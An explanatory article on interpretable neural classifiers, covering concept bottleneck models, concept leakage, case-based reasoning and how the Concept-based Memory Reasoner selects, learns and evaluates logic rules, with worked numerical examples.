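# Concept-based memory and case-based explanation in neural networks

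## Concepts, stored cases and memory in a neural classifier

A neural classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a species name to a photograph, by passing the input through layers of arithmetic. The network learns the numbers used in this arithmetic, called parameters, by training on labelled examples. A modern network has millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why a particular photograph received its label.

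The field of explainable artificial intelligence addresses this problem. Much of its work is post hoc, meaning that a second method is used to explain the output of an already trained classifier. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead review networks whose own structure produces an explanation in the same computation as the prediction. The survey covers concept-based networks, which compute human-understandable properties as an intermediate step towards the label, prototype-based networks, which compare the input with representative cases, and rule-based networks, which contain logical rules in their architecture.

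A network with concept-based memory keeps an explicit store of entries written in readable concepts, picks an entry for each input, and presents that entry as the reason for the label. A person can inspect the entries but may not be able to follow how the network picks one, because an ordinary neural network usually makes the selection.

### The concept bottleneck model

A concept is a human-named property of an input, such as "red" or "has a beard", that a model predicts as an intermediate step. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design in which every final prediction passes through such properties. One of its two test problems was bird identification, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A network called the concept encoder maps each photograph to 112 predictions about wing colour, beak shape and similar attributes, and the task predictor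 then maps those predictions to a species. For a photograph of a crow, the encoder should give a high value to "black wings" and a low one to "red wings". The design is called a bottleneck because the task predictor receives only these 112 values.

The encoder learns the concepts through concept supervision rather than discovering them by itself. Each training example includes the input, the correct label and an annotation for every concept, and training penalises wrong concept predictions as well as wrong labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. In the first, the encoder and the task predictor learn separately, each from the true annotations. In the second, the encoder learns first and the task predictor then learns from its outputs. In the third, both learn jointly, and a setting controls the weight of concept errors relative to label errors.

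Accuracy fell only slightly on the birds, where the jointly trained model got 19.9% of species wrong, against 17.5% for a standard network. About 3% of its concept predictions were wrong. On the second task, grading knee arthritis from x-rays, the bottleneck model used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and did slightly better than the standard one (a root mean square error of 0.418 against 0.441, on a scale from 0 to 3).

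The original bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is annotated as having black wings, even in a photograph where the wings are out of view. The encoder can match the annotation for that photograph only by using something other than the wings. A model trained on these annotations can therefore have high concept accuracy even if its "black wings" output depends on the beak.

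### Hard concepts, soft concepts and leakage

The encoder outputs a number for each concept, which is usually read as a probability. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) interpret an output of 0.8 for "red" as an 80% probability that the input is red. The designer then has to decide what to pass to the task predictor. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) makes the standard distinction between hard concepts, where the predictor accepts only true or false, and soft concepts, where it accepts the probabilities themselves.

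Soft concepts usually give better labels, partly because their probabilities can carry information about the input beyond the concepts themselves. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images and trained an encoder on just two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", which were both false for every remaining image. They then froze the encoder and trained a task predictor to classify each digit as odd or even from the two probabilities alone. The predictor reached 69% accuracy, whereas true concept values would have left it guessing, at 50%.

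The probabilities carried information that the concept names did not. A soft output depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and that distance varies systematically among digits that are not fours. The task predictor learned to use this pattern. This is called leakage, which occurs when a concept's representation carries information beyond the concept's meaning and that information affects the label. Joint training makes leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues built a label out of three independent concepts and trained a model that had room for only two. The model still separated the classes almost perfectly because information about the third concept leaked through the other two. It scored 0.999 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, whereas a network given the true values of the same two concepts scored 0.875.

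Later work measures leakage with mutual information, I(A; B), which is zero when knowing A does not help predict B and grows as it helps more. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) states the two usual forms, where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is its predicted representation and Y is the label. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) exceeds I(C; Y), so the prediction reveals more about the label than the concept itself could. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the prediction for one concept reveals more about another concept than the true values would.

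A low score on these measures does not by itself show that a model works as intended. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both measures for four architectures, with a single training run each. The variant known as ECBM scores only 0.0017 for task leakage, against 0.0523 for the plain bottleneck model. Its concepts leak little because it predicts the label from the image instead of from the concepts. Any path by which the input affects the label without passing through the concepts is called a sidechannel.

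*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that hard models have no leakage by definition, because the encoder learns without the label and rounding removes any remaining extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident. They found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, drawn at random, captured more about the digit images than one would expect. Their position seems safer, because rounding limits each concept to a single bit but does not guarantee that the bit means what its name suggests. For example, if an encoder mistakes some nines for fours, a hard "four" passes on evidence that the digit is odd.

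Espinosa Zarlenga questions whether leakage is always a fault, because concept lists are normally incomplete. If nobody annotated "scales", a model restricted to the remaining concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles, and some leakage may be the only way to keep it accurate. He adds that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems too strong for a model with hard concepts and a readable task predictor. Its labels will be wrong more often, but a user can still recompute them from the displayed values.

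### Correcting a concept by hand

The bottleneck also allows concept interventions, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one and the task predictor computes the label again. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can switch "bone spur" off and see whether the arthritis grade changes. Koh and colleagues simulated such interventions with the recorded annotations. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

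Interventions also test whether the model's predictions depend on its concepts as labeled. When Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model with too little weight on concept errors, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse. Its "bone spur" value no longer matched actual bone spurs, and the task predictor had learned to rely on the mismatched value. A sidechannel also makes the test less reliable, because it may still pass the uncorrected information to the task predictor.

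Correcting a soft concept also requires choosing a number for it. The jointly trained bird model passed on unbounded scores, which have no obvious value for "true", so Koh and colleagues set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its scores in the training data if it was true, and to the 5th if it was false.

When a person intervenes to correct a wrong concept for one photograph, the classifier normally still makes the same mistake on the next photograph with the same problem. Reusing the correction requires a memory, and artificial intelligence has an older tradition of reasoning from memory.

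### Case-based reasoning

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, illustrate the tradition with a physician whose patient reminds him of another patient from two weeks earlier. He uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment to decide on the present one. Case-based reasoning turns this habit into a method: a program stores past problems with their solutions and solves a new problem by starting from a similar old one. Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, describe the cycle:

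1. Retrieve one or more stored cases that resemble the new problem.
2. Reuse the stored solution, adapting it where the two problems differ.
3. Revise the proposed solution after trying it out or asking an expert.
4. Retain the new problem and its final solution as a further case.

A neural memory usually only retrieves an entry and reuses what it holds. A person makes any revisions, by editing an entry or correcting an output, and the memory is normally filled during training and fixed afterwards. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that case-based explanations of an existing network generally use only retrieval. A separate program finds the training examples nearest to the input and shows them to the user.

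In 1994, Aamodt and Plaza reserved the word "case" for richly structured records and did not use it for a plain list of feature values with a class attached. Most neural memories are closer to what they called exemplar-based reasoning, a simpler relative of case-based reasoning that returns the class of the most similar past case without adapting it.

Neural networks also retrieve cases differently from classical systems. In the classical systems that Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues review, a case is often a set of named attributes, and its similarity to the new problem is a weighted average over them. An expert could set the weights, and anybody could look them up. A neural memory typically compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from the input and whose individual positions have no names. In Aamodt and Plaza's example of a physician who is reminded of an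 earlier patient, the resemblance should lie in important symptoms and not, say, in hair colour. A user can check this when the attributes are named, but when the system compares embeddings, the user sees the earlier patient and has to guess what the resemblance was. Poché and colleagues make the same point with two objects that are both red and round, where the viewer may credit the colour while the model relied on the shape.

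### Reading a memory by attention

The usual way to retrieve from a neural memory is a calculation known as attention. The network turns the input into an embedding, the query. Every entry has an embedding of its own, and a similarity measure compares the query with each of them and produces one score per entry. A function called the softmax converts the scores s₁, …, sₘ into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₘ))

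A component called the selector determines which entry applies by giving each one a positive weight, with the weights adding up to one. The model then either averages the contents of all entries according to their weights or takes only the content of the entry with the highest weight.

In this example, a memory has three entries, each recording whether "red" is true (1) or false (0). The query is (1, 2), and the score is the dot product, which multiplies two lists position by position and adds up the results.

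| Entry | Embedding | Score | exp(score) | Weight | "Red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.452 | 1 |
| B | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.274 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.274 | 0 |

Choosing a single entry selects A and returns "red". The weighted average is 0.452 × 1 + 0.274 × 0 + 0.274 × 0 = 0.452, which is below one half and rounds to "not red". The two readings therefore give opposite answers for the same memory and query. Under the weighted reading, a display that showed only the top entry would present a red item as the reason for the prediction "not red". That explanation would not be faithful, because it would not show what determined the prediction. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all three raises the weight of A to 0.576, and the two readings then agree.

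Designers accept the weighted version because it suits training. A small change in a parameter shifts the weights slightly, so the training procedure can calculate which direction improves the result, whereas a strict choice either changes completely or stays the same. Models combine weighting and strict choice in different ways. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) averages over a memory of image parts and then rounds the resulting concepts to true or false. In *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), attention selects the most relevant logic rule, and the model then executes that rule exactly.

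Softmax weights add up to one even when every entry fits the input badly, so some entry always gets the largest weight. Case-based reasoning avoided this problem by retrieving only cases whose similarity exceeded a fixed threshold. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, use a similar rule for their memory of past mistakes. If no stored mistake is close enough to the new input, the memory does not affect the prediction.

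### Stored cases, prototypes and rules

Suppose a model has to recognise apples. It could keep a stored case, such as a particular photograph of an apple from its training data, including irrelevant details like the table the apple was lying on. It could instead keep a prototype, a representative item that stands for many inputs. Training may construct the prototype, or the designer may pick a typical example from the data. Or the model could keep the rule "red and round and not square", which lists only the relevant properties.

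The three forms differ in how much a reader must interpret. Someone who looks at a photograph or an image prototype must work out which of its features matter. Debot and colleagues object to image prototypes because a strange pattern of pixels can remain unclear however prominently a model displays it. A rule lists the concepts it uses, so the reader doesn't have to infer them, but it inherits every weakness of those concepts. For example, a rule still lists only "red" even if that concept also encodes leaked information about the background.

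The word "case" can cover all of these, provided it means a stored item that a model retrieves and applies to a new input. In that sense each of the following models has a memory of cases:

- In the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) of Debot and colleagues, an entry is an embedding that decodes into a logic rule, in which each concept must be true, must be false or does not matter.
- In the Prototype-Grounded Concept Model (PGCM) of Colamonaco and colleagues, an entry is a prototype of an image part together with the concept values that belong to it.
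- In the Concept Bottleneck Memory Model (CB2M) of Steinmann and colleagues, an entry is the encoding of an input that the model got wrong, paired with a person's corrections to its concepts.

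## How a memory of rules makes one prediction

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photograph shows an apple. It keeps its logic rules in a memory called the rulebook. A task with several classes needs one question per class, and each class has its own rules. In Debot and colleagues' experiments, the rulebook held at most three rules for each bird species, five for each facial attribute and twenty for each possible sum of two handwritten digits.

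One prediction takes four steps:

1. The concept encoder maps the photograph to a probability for every concept.
2. The selector maps the same photograph to a weight for every entry in the rulebook.
3. A decoder turns the embedding stored in an entry into a logic rule.
4. The model evaluates the rule on the concept predictions and so obtains the label.

Neural networks carry out the first three steps, and the last is logic that a person could repeat on paper. The decoding does not depend on the photograph, so the model can decode every entry once, when training ends, and people can read the whole rulebook before any new input arrives.

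### The three factors of the model

Debot and colleagues write the model as a product of three probabilities:

p(y, r, c | x) = p(y | c, r) · p(r | x) · p(c | x)

Here x is the photograph, c is a list of true or false values for the concepts, r is a rule, and y is the label, which is 1 for "apple" and 0 otherwise. The left side is the probability of one combination of label, rule and concept values, given the photograph.

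The factor p(c | x) is the concept encoder. It gives each concept its own probability and treats the concepts as independent given the photograph, so the probability of a whole list is the product of its entries' probabilities. If the encoder gives 0.9 to "red", 0.2 to "square" and 0.6 to "table", the list "red, not square, table" has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432.

The factor p(r | x) is the selector. It works through the number of the memory slot, s:

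p(r | x) = Σₛ p(r | s) · p(s | x)

The first term describes which rule slot s holds, and the second, p(s | x), is the weight that the selector gives to that slot. CMR's selector is a small network that outputs one score per slot, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Debot and colleagues compare this to attention over a memory, but the selector doesn't use the stored embeddings to compute the weights. If somebody replaced the rule in slot 1 after training, the selector would give the new rule the same weight it gave the old one for the same input.

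The factor p(y | c, r) is the task predictor. A rule applied to a list of true and false values is either satisfied or not, so this factor is always 0 or 1 and doesn't need to be learned.

The factorisation also shows that the photograph can affect the label along two paths, one through the concept values and one through the choice of rule. The second path is a sidechannel, so Debot and Marra (2025) class CMR as a sidechannel model in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. Many other sidechannel models pass an embedding to the task predictor, whereas CMR passes only the choice of a slot.

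### How an embedding becomes a rule

Each entry in the rulebook is an embedding of 100 to 1,000 numbers, depending on the experiment. From this embedding, the decoder produces three scores for every concept, one for each role the concept can play in the rule. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and each concept takes its most probable role.

| Role | What the rule requires | Factor in the calculation |
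|---|---|---|
| Positive (P) | The concept is true | Probability of the concept |
| Negative (N) | The concept is false | 1 minus that probability |
| Irrelevant (I) | Nothing | 1 |

The rule is the conjunction of these requirements, so all of them must hold. If an entry decodes to P for "red", N for "square" and I for "table", its rule is "red and not square". An entry with N, N and I gives "not red and not square", which might be a rule for green apples. If every concept is irrelevant, the rule has no requirements and any input satisfies it.

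During training the roles stay uncertain, so an entry represents a distribution over rules instead of a single rule. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, a lecture at the University of Cambridge, Barbiero (2025) gives an example in which the first concept of an entry has probability 0.1 of being positive, 0.6 of being negative and 0.3 of being irrelevant. After training, CMR rounds this to "negative". If the encoder gives that concept a probability of 0.9, the unrounded entry multiplies the rule's score by 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.45, while the rounded entry multiplies it by only 0.1. Debot and colleagues report that the role probabilities are usually fairly close to 0 or 1 after training, in which case rounding changes little.

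Since each concept can take one of three roles, there are 27 possible rules for the three concepts of the apple example and about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ for the 37 concepts that Debot and colleagues used with photographs of faces. The rulebook holds only a handful of rules for each class, so it is short enough to read.

A conjunction cannot express "or", so each alternative needs its own rule. Two handwritten digits add up to 17 if the first is a nine and the second an eight, or the other way round, and CMR stores a rule for each case. These rules are longer than the apple rules. The digit task has twenty concepts, ten for each image, and a typical rule requires two to be true and the other eighteen to be false.

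A conjunction also fails if any requirement fails. If a rule has twenty relevant concepts and the encoder gets each right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all twenty right only 82% of the time. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) attribute CMR's poor results on tasks with more than a hundred concepts to this brittleness. They generalise CMR by allowing other kinds of expression in the memory, such as linear equations, where one wrong concept shifts the result without cancelling it.

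### From the rules to a probability

To predict a label for a new photograph, CMR combines the selector's weights, the roles and the concept probabilities in one formula:

p(y = 1 | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · Πᵢ ( 1[rᵢ = I] + 1[rᵢ = P] · p(cᵢ | x) + 1[rᵢ = N] · p(¬cᵢ | x) )

The sum runs over the slots and the product over the concepts. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The role of concept i in the rule of slot s is rᵢ. Each concept has exactly one role in a rule, so only one of the three terms inside the large brackets remains, which is the factor listed for that role in the table of roles.

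Debot and colleagues illustrate the model with an apple and the concepts "red", "square" and "table". Suppose, for illustration, that the concept probabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, as before, and that the selector gives the first rule a weight of 0.85 and the second a weight of 0.15.

| Rule | "Red" | "Square" | "Table" | Score | Selector's weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
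| 1: red and not square | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.612 |
| 2: not red and not square | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.012 |

The prediction is 0.612 + 0.012 = 0.624. This is above one half, so the label is "apple".

The score of 0.72 is the probability that the photograph satisfies rule 1. We can check this by adding the probabilities of the two lists of concept values that satisfy the rule. "Red, not square, table" has probability 0.432, and "red, not square, no table" has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288, for a total of 0.72. The product 0.9 × 0.8 gives the same number without listing anything, which avoids a lot of computation with 37 concepts, where there are about 137 billion lists.

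This shortcut assumes that the concepts are independent, but some are not. Suppose an encoder looking at a handwritten digit gives 0.7 to "three" and 0.3 to "five". A three is never a five, so the rule "three and not five" should score 0.7. The formula multiplies 0.7 for "three" by 0.7 for "not five" and gives 0.49.

### The same apple with hard concepts

In their experiments, Debot and colleagues round every concept probability to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 50%, before passing it to the task predictor, mainly to prevent leakage. The apple then counts as red, on a table and not square. Rule 1 scores 1, rule 2 scores 0, and the prediction is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

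The soft prediction of 0.624 reflects uncertainty about both the concepts and the rule. The hard prediction of 0.85 is the total weight of the rules that the input satisfies. It leaves out the encoder's uncertainty, so it should not be read as the model's overall confidence. If the probability of "red" falls from 0.9 to 0.55, the soft prediction drops to 0.428 and the label changes to "not apple", but the hard prediction stays at 0.85. If it falls to 0.45, the soft prediction drops only to 0.372, while the hard prediction drops to 0.15.

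Rounding helps with long rules because a product of many numbers below one becomes small even when each is high. For example, a rule with fourteen relevant concepts, all predicted correctly with 95% confidence, scores only 0.49 with soft concepts but 1 with hard concepts.

### What the user sees

The explanation of a prediction consists of the concept predictions, the selected rule and the label that follows from them. For the apple, a user sees that the model predicted "red" and "not square", applied the rule "red and not square" and obtained "apple". The model also predicted a value for "table", but the rule marks that concept as irrelevant, so the user knows it did not affect the evaluation of this rule. Anyone who accepts the concept values and the choice of rule can verify the label.

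In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, the paper on which the lecture draws, Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) describe this design as neural generation followed by interpretable execution. They compare it to a thermostat with 365 knobs, of which only one works on any given day. A light shows which one, so the owner has to understand only one knob at a time. They also propose that a system is interpretable to a user who can accurately forecast its outputs. CMR passes this test for its last step, because the concept values and the selected rule determine the answer. To forecast the label from the photograph alone, a user would also have to know which rule the neural network will select.

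Explanations are weaker when the model answers "no". Every useful rule in the rulebook for apples describes apples, so when the model rejects a photograph, the explanation is a rule that the photograph failed to satisfy. For a red cushion, the user might see "red and not square" and notice that the cushion is square. This explains why that rule failed, but not why the selector chose it over another. Debot and colleagues do not require the rule selected for a negative example to resemble the example, and they list the restriction to positive explanations among the model's limitations.

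The formula adds up the contributions of all the rules, so the top rule alone can contradict the label, as with any weighted reading of a memory. This hardly matters in the soft version of the apple example, where rule 1 supplies 98% of the result.

Accounts of the model differ on whether a prediction uses all the rules. Debot and Marra say that inference evaluates only the rule the selector indicates, but their formula sums over all rules. In the mixture models of De Santis and colleagues, the selector draws one expression at random according to the weights, and the model computes the label from that expression alone, so the displayed expression is always the one that produced the label. However, for the apple with hard concepts, this procedure would output "apple" in about 85% of runs and "not apple" in the rest, for the same photograph. Always using the rule with the highest weight would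 give the same prediction every time and ensure that the displayed rule produced it, but would ignore the other rules.

The division into concepts and rules also affects concept interventions. Suppose the apple is green and the encoder wrongly predicted "red". When a person corrects the concept, rule 1 fails and rule 2, "not red and not square", now holds. The selector still gives rule 2 a weight of only 0.15, because its input is the photograph and not the corrected concepts. The prediction therefore falls from 0.85 to 0.15, and the label, which was correct before the intervention, is now wrong.

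Other versions of the selector could avoid this. For the digit sums, Debot and colleagues gave the selector the concept predictions as input, which they recommend only as an option when the concepts contain everything the task needs. They also tested concept interventions on this task, and correcting the concepts made the labels perfect. That result is weak evidence about a selector that uses an embedding of the photograph. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* describes a successor to CMR whose memory also holds rules that define some concepts in terms of others. Its selector uses both an embedding and the concepts the rule starts from, so a correction can influence which rule applies.

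### The Deep Concept Reasoner

CMR grew out of the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), an earlier model introduced in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023). DCR produces the same kind of rule as CMR, but it has no memory and generates a new rule for every input.

DCR represents each concept with a truth degree, which is a number between 0 and 1 like the concept probabilities in CMR, and an embedding, which can hold more information about the concept in this particular input. For each class, two neural networks take the embeddings as input. One determines whether a concept appears in the rule as it is or negated, and the other determines whether the concept is relevant. Together they give each concept a positive, negative or irrelevant role, as in CMR.

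The paper's example is a banana that is soft, yellow and not round. The relevance network outputs 0 for "soft" and 1 for "round" and "yellow", and the role network negates "round". The resulting rule is "not round and yellow". DCR then evaluates this rule using only the truth degrees, so the embeddings influence which rule DCR builds but do not appear in the rule.

A concept counts as relevant if its relevance score is above the average for that input, and the designer can adjust this threshold to get shorter or longer rules. To evaluate a rule, Barbiero and colleagues use a fuzzy logic in which a conjunction is as true as its least true part. For the apple with truth degrees of 0.9 for "red" and 0.2 for "square", the rule "red and not square" gets the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.8, whereas CMR's product gives 0.72. Under this logic, a rule's truth degree does not fall just because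 the rule is longer.

Because the networks generate a new rule for each input, there is no list of rules to inspect beforehand. Two photographs of similar apples may get the rules "red and not square" and "red and not square and table", and a third may get a rule that nobody has seen. Barbiero and colleagues partly address this by collecting the rules that DCR generates for the training data, rounding them to ordinary logic and joining them with "or". For digit sums, this gives a readable definition of 17 as "nine and eight, or eight and nine". In their published examples, which all come from small problems with known rules, the rounded rules disagree with the fuzzy ones in at most 0.02% of cases. The collection covers only rules that DCR has already generated, and Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that it only approximates the model's overall behaviour.

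De Santis and colleagues treat DCR as the limiting case of a rulebook with infinitely many entries. This is accurate for the fuzzy rules, whose roles can take any value between 0 and 1. Rounding the roles makes the number of possible rules finite, but with dozens of concepts there are still far too many for anyone to check.

Debot and Marra raise another objection, about the single rule a user does see. Suppose a model has five concepts, all true for some input, and DCR produces a rule that requires all five. The rule gives the label "yes", but so would a rule that required only two of the concepts, or one that required none, in which case the networks would have determined the label without the concepts. The user cannot tell why DCR produced this rule instead of a shorter one.

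However, Barbiero and colleagues found that DCR's explanations were very stable, changing far less than those of LIME, a popular post hoc method, when an input changed slightly. DCR can also process concepts that were absent during training, because its networks read one concept embedding at a time. Barbiero and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces, with partly different attributes for training and testing. DCR still performed well, while interpretable models that used only the truth degrees did little better than guessing. CMR would need retraining to process new concepts, because its decoder has a fixed set of outputs for each concept.

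Unlike DCR, CMR has a fixed rulebook in which people can intervene. For example, an expert who knows that apples can be green can add the rule "not red and not square" during training, and the selector can learn when to use it.

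## How the rules are learned and how accurate the result is

CMR learns its rules from examples annotated with labels and concept values. Training adjusts the encoder, the selector, the stored embeddings and the decoder together until the model gives these annotations a high probability.

### Fitting the labels

For a photograph x with annotated concept values c and label y, Debot and colleagues start from this quantity, which they add up over the training data and maximise:

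Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | x) + log Σₛ p(s | x) · p(y | c, s)

The sum on the left is high when the encoder predicts the annotated concepts. The part on the right is high when the selector puts its weight on slots whose rules give the annotated label. During training an entry still stands for a distribution over rules, so the probability that slot s answers "apple" is

p(y = 1 | c, s) = Πᵢ ( p(rᵢ = I | s) + p(rᵢ = P | s) · 1[cᵢ = 1] + p(rᵢ = N | s) · 1[cᵢ = 0] )

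Each factor is the probability that the rule accepts the value of one concept. Take an apple that is red, not square and on a table, and an entry that training has only half formed:

| Concept | Value | Positive | Negative | Irrelevant | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | True | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "Square" | False | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "Table" | True | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

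The entry predicts "apple" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, and training can raise this by shifting probability towards roles consistent with the apple. For a photograph labelled "not apple", the objective uses 1 minus the product. Using the product also limits the computation needed for training, which grows only with the number of concepts times the number of slots.

In the experiments with handwritten digits, Debot and colleagues train the rules on the annotated concept values. With faces, birds and restaurant reviews, they use the encoder's rounded predictions instead, so that the rules can adapt to the encoder's mistakes.

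### Why a good fit does not give a good rule

Suppose a rulebook has two rules, one with no requirements, which every photograph satisfies, and one that requires the object to be both red and blue all over, which no photograph satisfies. If the selector picks the empty rule for every apple and the impossible rule for everything else, all the labels are right and the likelihood cannot improve, even though neither rule describes apples and the selector alone determines each label.

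Debot and colleagues want rules that resemble the inputs they apply to. They borrow the idea of a prototype from cognitive science and add a factor, the regulariser, that rewards resemblance:

log Σₛ p(s | x) · p(y | c, s) · p_reg(c | s)^y

p_reg(c | s) = Πᵢ ( 0.5 · p(rᵢ = I | s) + p(rᵢ = P | s) · 1[cᵢ = 1] + p(rᵢ = N | s) · 1[cᵢ = 0] )

This is the earlier product, except that an "irrelevant" role now counts as 0.5 instead of 1. A role that matches the concept's value still counts as 1, and a role that contradicts it counts as 0.

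The effect is easiest to see with a single concept and two positive examples that select the same rule. The table shows the product of the two examples' scores.

| Value of the concept | Role in the rule | Likelihood | Regulariser | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True in both examples | Positive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True in both examples | Irrelevant | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True in one, false in the other | Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
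| True in one, false in the other | Irrelevant | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True in one, false in the other | Half positive, half negative | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

When the concept is true in both examples, "positive" and "irrelevant" have the same likelihood, and the regulariser favours "positive". When the examples disagree, the regulariser alone is not enough, because it gives an even split between "positive" and "negative" as good a score as "irrelevant". Rounding such a split after training would produce a requirement that one of the two examples violates. The split has a low likelihood, however, so only "irrelevant" scores well on both the likelihood and the regulariser.

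The regulariser is inside the sum over slots, so it trains the selector as well as the rules. For the red apple on the table, the rule "red and not square" has a regulariser score of 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the empty rule only 0.5³ = 0.125. Both give the right label, but the objective is higher if the selector chooses the rule that describes the apple.

An even more specific rule, "red and not square and table", would score 1, but it fails for apples in trees, so if the rulebook has only one slot for red apples, the best rule ignores the table. With a spare slot, two rules score better under the objective, one for red apples on tables and one for red apples elsewhere. The concepts CMR marks as irrelevant therefore depend partly on how many rules it can store.

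The exponent y in the objective switches the regulariser off for negative examples, because y is 0 for them and anything raised to the power 0 is 1. The regulariser favours rules that resemble the example, but because the rules are conjunctions, a rule that closely resembled a square red cushion would accept it, and CMR would classify the cushion as an apple. To reject the cushion, the selector must choose a rule that the cushion violates. Negative examples still affect the rules through the likelihood.

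In other logic-based models, too, different sets of rules can fit the data equally well. *LogicCBMs* (2025) adds a layer of logic gates to a concept bottleneck model, with each gate combining a pair of concepts. Training can choose the pairs as well as the gates, but the paper uses random pairs because they gave equivalent accuracy. It suggests that the layer has enough redundancy for the rest of training to find suitable relations whatever the pairs are.

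### Balancing fit against resemblance

The regulariser and the likelihood can conflict, so Debot and colleagues raise the label probability p(y | c, s) to a power β. A larger β penalises wrong labels more heavily relative to poor resemblance. If β is too small, CMR may learn rules that in practice can only be used to answer "yes".

The value of β can decide which role CMR gives a concept that is nearly always true. Suppose ten positive examples select the same rule with full weight, and the concept is true in nine of them. The best compromise makes the concept positive with probability (8 − β) / (10 + β) and irrelevant otherwise. For β = 1 this probability is 0.64, so CMR rounds the role to "positive" and the finished rule rejects the tenth example. For β = 4 it is 0.29, and the role becomes "irrelevant". In a real run the selector might also send the tenth example to another rule, but the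 direction of the effect is the same. The table's result for "irrelevant" therefore holds when the examples are evenly split, but not whenever they disagree.

The odd one out may be a concept that the encoder got wrong. This fits what Debot and colleagues advise, which is to choose a larger β when some concepts are hard to predict, so that CMR can leave unreliable concepts out of its rules. They used a β of 0.1 for the digit sums, where the encoder is almost perfect, and 30 for faces.

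They also reset the selector to random parameters several times during training, every 10 to 40 passes through the data, to help it escape poor solutions. This seems useful because, in the formula, a slot affects the objective in proportion to its weight. A slot that gets little weight early on therefore hardly learns, and training then does little to raise its weight. A reset spreads the weight over the slots again without changing the stored rules.

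CMR is somewhat laborious to tune because the value of β, the time between resets and the size of the rulebook all differ between data sets. *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models* (Debot and Marra, 2024) combines two predictors in one model, one that people can inspect as a whole and one that explains single inputs. In preliminary tests, the model was about as accurate as its competitors, and it was less sensitive to such settings.

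### Recovering known rules

Debot and colleagues presented their results in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Two of their data sets have known rules, so they can check whether CMR finds them. Both use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

MNIST+ is the digit-sum task, with nineteen possible sums. In C-MNIST, each input is a single red or green digit, and the model must decide whether it is even and whether it is odd. The two colours are included as concepts but don't affect the answer. CMR found all the correct rules in all three training runs on both data sets. For C-MNIST, it learned rules such as "even if the digit is a two", with both colours marked as irrelevant.

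This is good evidence that the training procedure works, but the digit sums suit the objective unusually well. Every pair of digits produces one list of twenty concept values, and the true rule for that pair is an exact copy of the list, which is what the regulariser rewards. CMR also has room to store all the rules, because it has up to twenty slots for each sum and at most ten pairs produce that sum.

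C-MNIST is the harder test because CMR has to learn to ignore colour. Five even digits in two colours give ten combinations, and CMR had at most six slots per question, so it could not store a separate rule for each combination. A rule that ignores both colours gets a regulariser score of 0.25, whereas a rule for one combination gets 1. Judging by the objective, ten slots would favour separate rules for red twos and green twos, which would still give correct labels but would wrongly suggest that colour matters. Debot and colleagues report that they chose the size of the rulebook and β partly by looking at the learned rules. This is a sensible way to build an interpretable model, but it weakens the claim that CMR discovers the rules unaided.

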